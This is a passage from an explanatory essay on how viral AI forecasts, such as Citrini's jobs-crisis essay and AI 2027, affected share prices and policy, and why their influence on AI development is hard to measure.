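The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*. Listeners heard occasional announcements that the programme was a drama, yet thousands panicked. Citrini's preface seems to have been similarly ineffective, so forecasters may not be able to rely on a disclaimer to keep readers from acting on a scenario.

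A rebuttal came on the Tuesday. Flight (2026), in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, pointed out that advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. He also mocked the idea that a hypothetical story could reveal the future of employment when economists struggle to forecast it two months ahead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, sets out the rest of his argument:

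- Even if AI can improve itself, businesses adopt new technology slowly at first, then faster, and then slowly again as fewer of them are left to convert.
- Replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power. As demand pushed up its price, AI would become more expensive than people for some tasks, and companies would stop replacing them.
- Cheaper production normally lowers prices and raises real incomes. For demand to collapse, wages would have to disappear and the owners of AI would have to spend almost none of their profits.

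Citrini could answer that the owners might spend too slowly or on the wrong things to prevent a crisis. Some commentators pointed to the early Industrial Revolution, when output per person in Britain rose while wages stagnated. Flight mainly disputed the economics and the speed of adoption, so investors could accept all of his argument and still expect AI to become very capable.

Investors did not have to believe the essay to sell. Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, blamed the fall on "crowded positioning and multiple equilibria", and compared it to a bank run that starts with a false rumour. In an invented example, a share costs $97 today and will be worth $100 next month if other investors hold on, or $90 if they sell. If *q* is the probability that they sell, the share's expected value next month is 100 − 10*q* dollars, so selling is better once *q* is above 30%. If an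 essay raises *q* from 20% to 40%, even an investor who thinks it is nonsense does better by selling.

In the earlier model of belief, such an essay can provide no evidence about AI (a likelihood ratio of 1) and still provide good evidence about what other readers will do (a much higher ratio).

The content was not new either. Laks Ganapathi, who runs the research firm Unicus, told Lichtenberg that her firm had published a very similar note in mid-January. If the argument had moved the market, some of the effect should have come then. The essay's vivid form and wide readership were probably what moved it. But studying only famous cases is misleading. People remember Citrini's essay because the market fell the next day, and analysts must have published many other gloomy scenarios that nobody has reason to remember.

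Later that week Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced that it would cut its workforce by 40% and told shareholders that AI tools had changed how to run a company. He is unlikely to have planned such a cut in the four days after Citrini's essay came out, so the cut is poor evidence of the essay's influence. Block's shares rose by nearly 14% the day after the announcement, which may matter more. If investors reward companies for replacing staff with AI, other managers have a reason to buy more of it, and AI developers will have more money to spend. No one has shown that the essay contributed to the rise in Block's shares.

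### Who read "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a better test than Citrini's essay of whether a forecast can speed up AI itself, because it describes a race between the United States and China, and readers who believe it may want their own side to hurry. Its authors have denied that they published the scenario to make it happen.

Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read the scenario. The economists Andrews and Farboodi also cite it among the works that discuss whether AI could threaten human existence.

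Neither fact shows that the scenario changed a decision. Vance could have read it and kept his existing views, including a strong interest in staying ahead of China. To attribute a policy to *AI 2027*, we would need a document or a participant's account connecting the two, or at least a change of course that officials had not already been considering. The same problem arose with *Situational Awareness* and the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project. Officials who already thought of AI as a race may have taken only details from a scenario about one.

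Share prices can't show whether *AI 2027* affected the stock market. President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world the day before it came out, and share prices fell steeply. Any effect of the scenario would have been far too small to see in that fall.

### From prices to research decisions

The size of a market reaction is a poor way to compare launches with forecasts, because the evidence about each is different in kind. The broad US market fell by similar amounts around DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and a work of fiction, although only the two AI models demonstrated anything.

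| Evidence | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier's study of GPT-3 | When rivals built similar models, and what some of the people involved said about it | What rivals would have done without GPT-3, except as a guess |
| Bond yields and share prices around launches | What investors came to expect | Whether anyone built AI sooner |
| Prices after Citrini's essay | How investors reacted on one day | What they would have done without the essay |
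| The readership of *AI 2027* | Who paid attention | What they did differently |

With 30 or 47 launches, economists can compare the real dates with thousands of random ones. There have been too few widely read forecasts for that, and researchers would have to choose them by some rule other than how much attention they got. They could take every forecast that a group such as the AI Futures Project or Epoch AI publishes, including those that nobody noticed, and test whether prices moved more on publication days than on other days.

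Even a clear result would only be evidence of what investors believe. We couldn't tell from share prices alone whether AI development would speed up or slow down. A fall in software shares could speed it up if the money moved to AI developers, or if frightened software companies bought more AI to cut their costs. It could also slow it down if those companies were important customers of AI developers and had less to spend, or if voters who feared for their jobs demanded restrictions.

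Cottier's study comes closest to measuring acceleration, because it looks at what developers did. To do the same for a forecast, a researcher would need to know when a company approved a large training run or ordered the chips for it, and what its managers had read and discussed beforehand. Companies keep most of this secret. Even with help from people inside the industry, Cottier could only narrow the effect of the best-known launch of its time to between one and 18 months. A forecast's effect would probably be smaller and harder to find.
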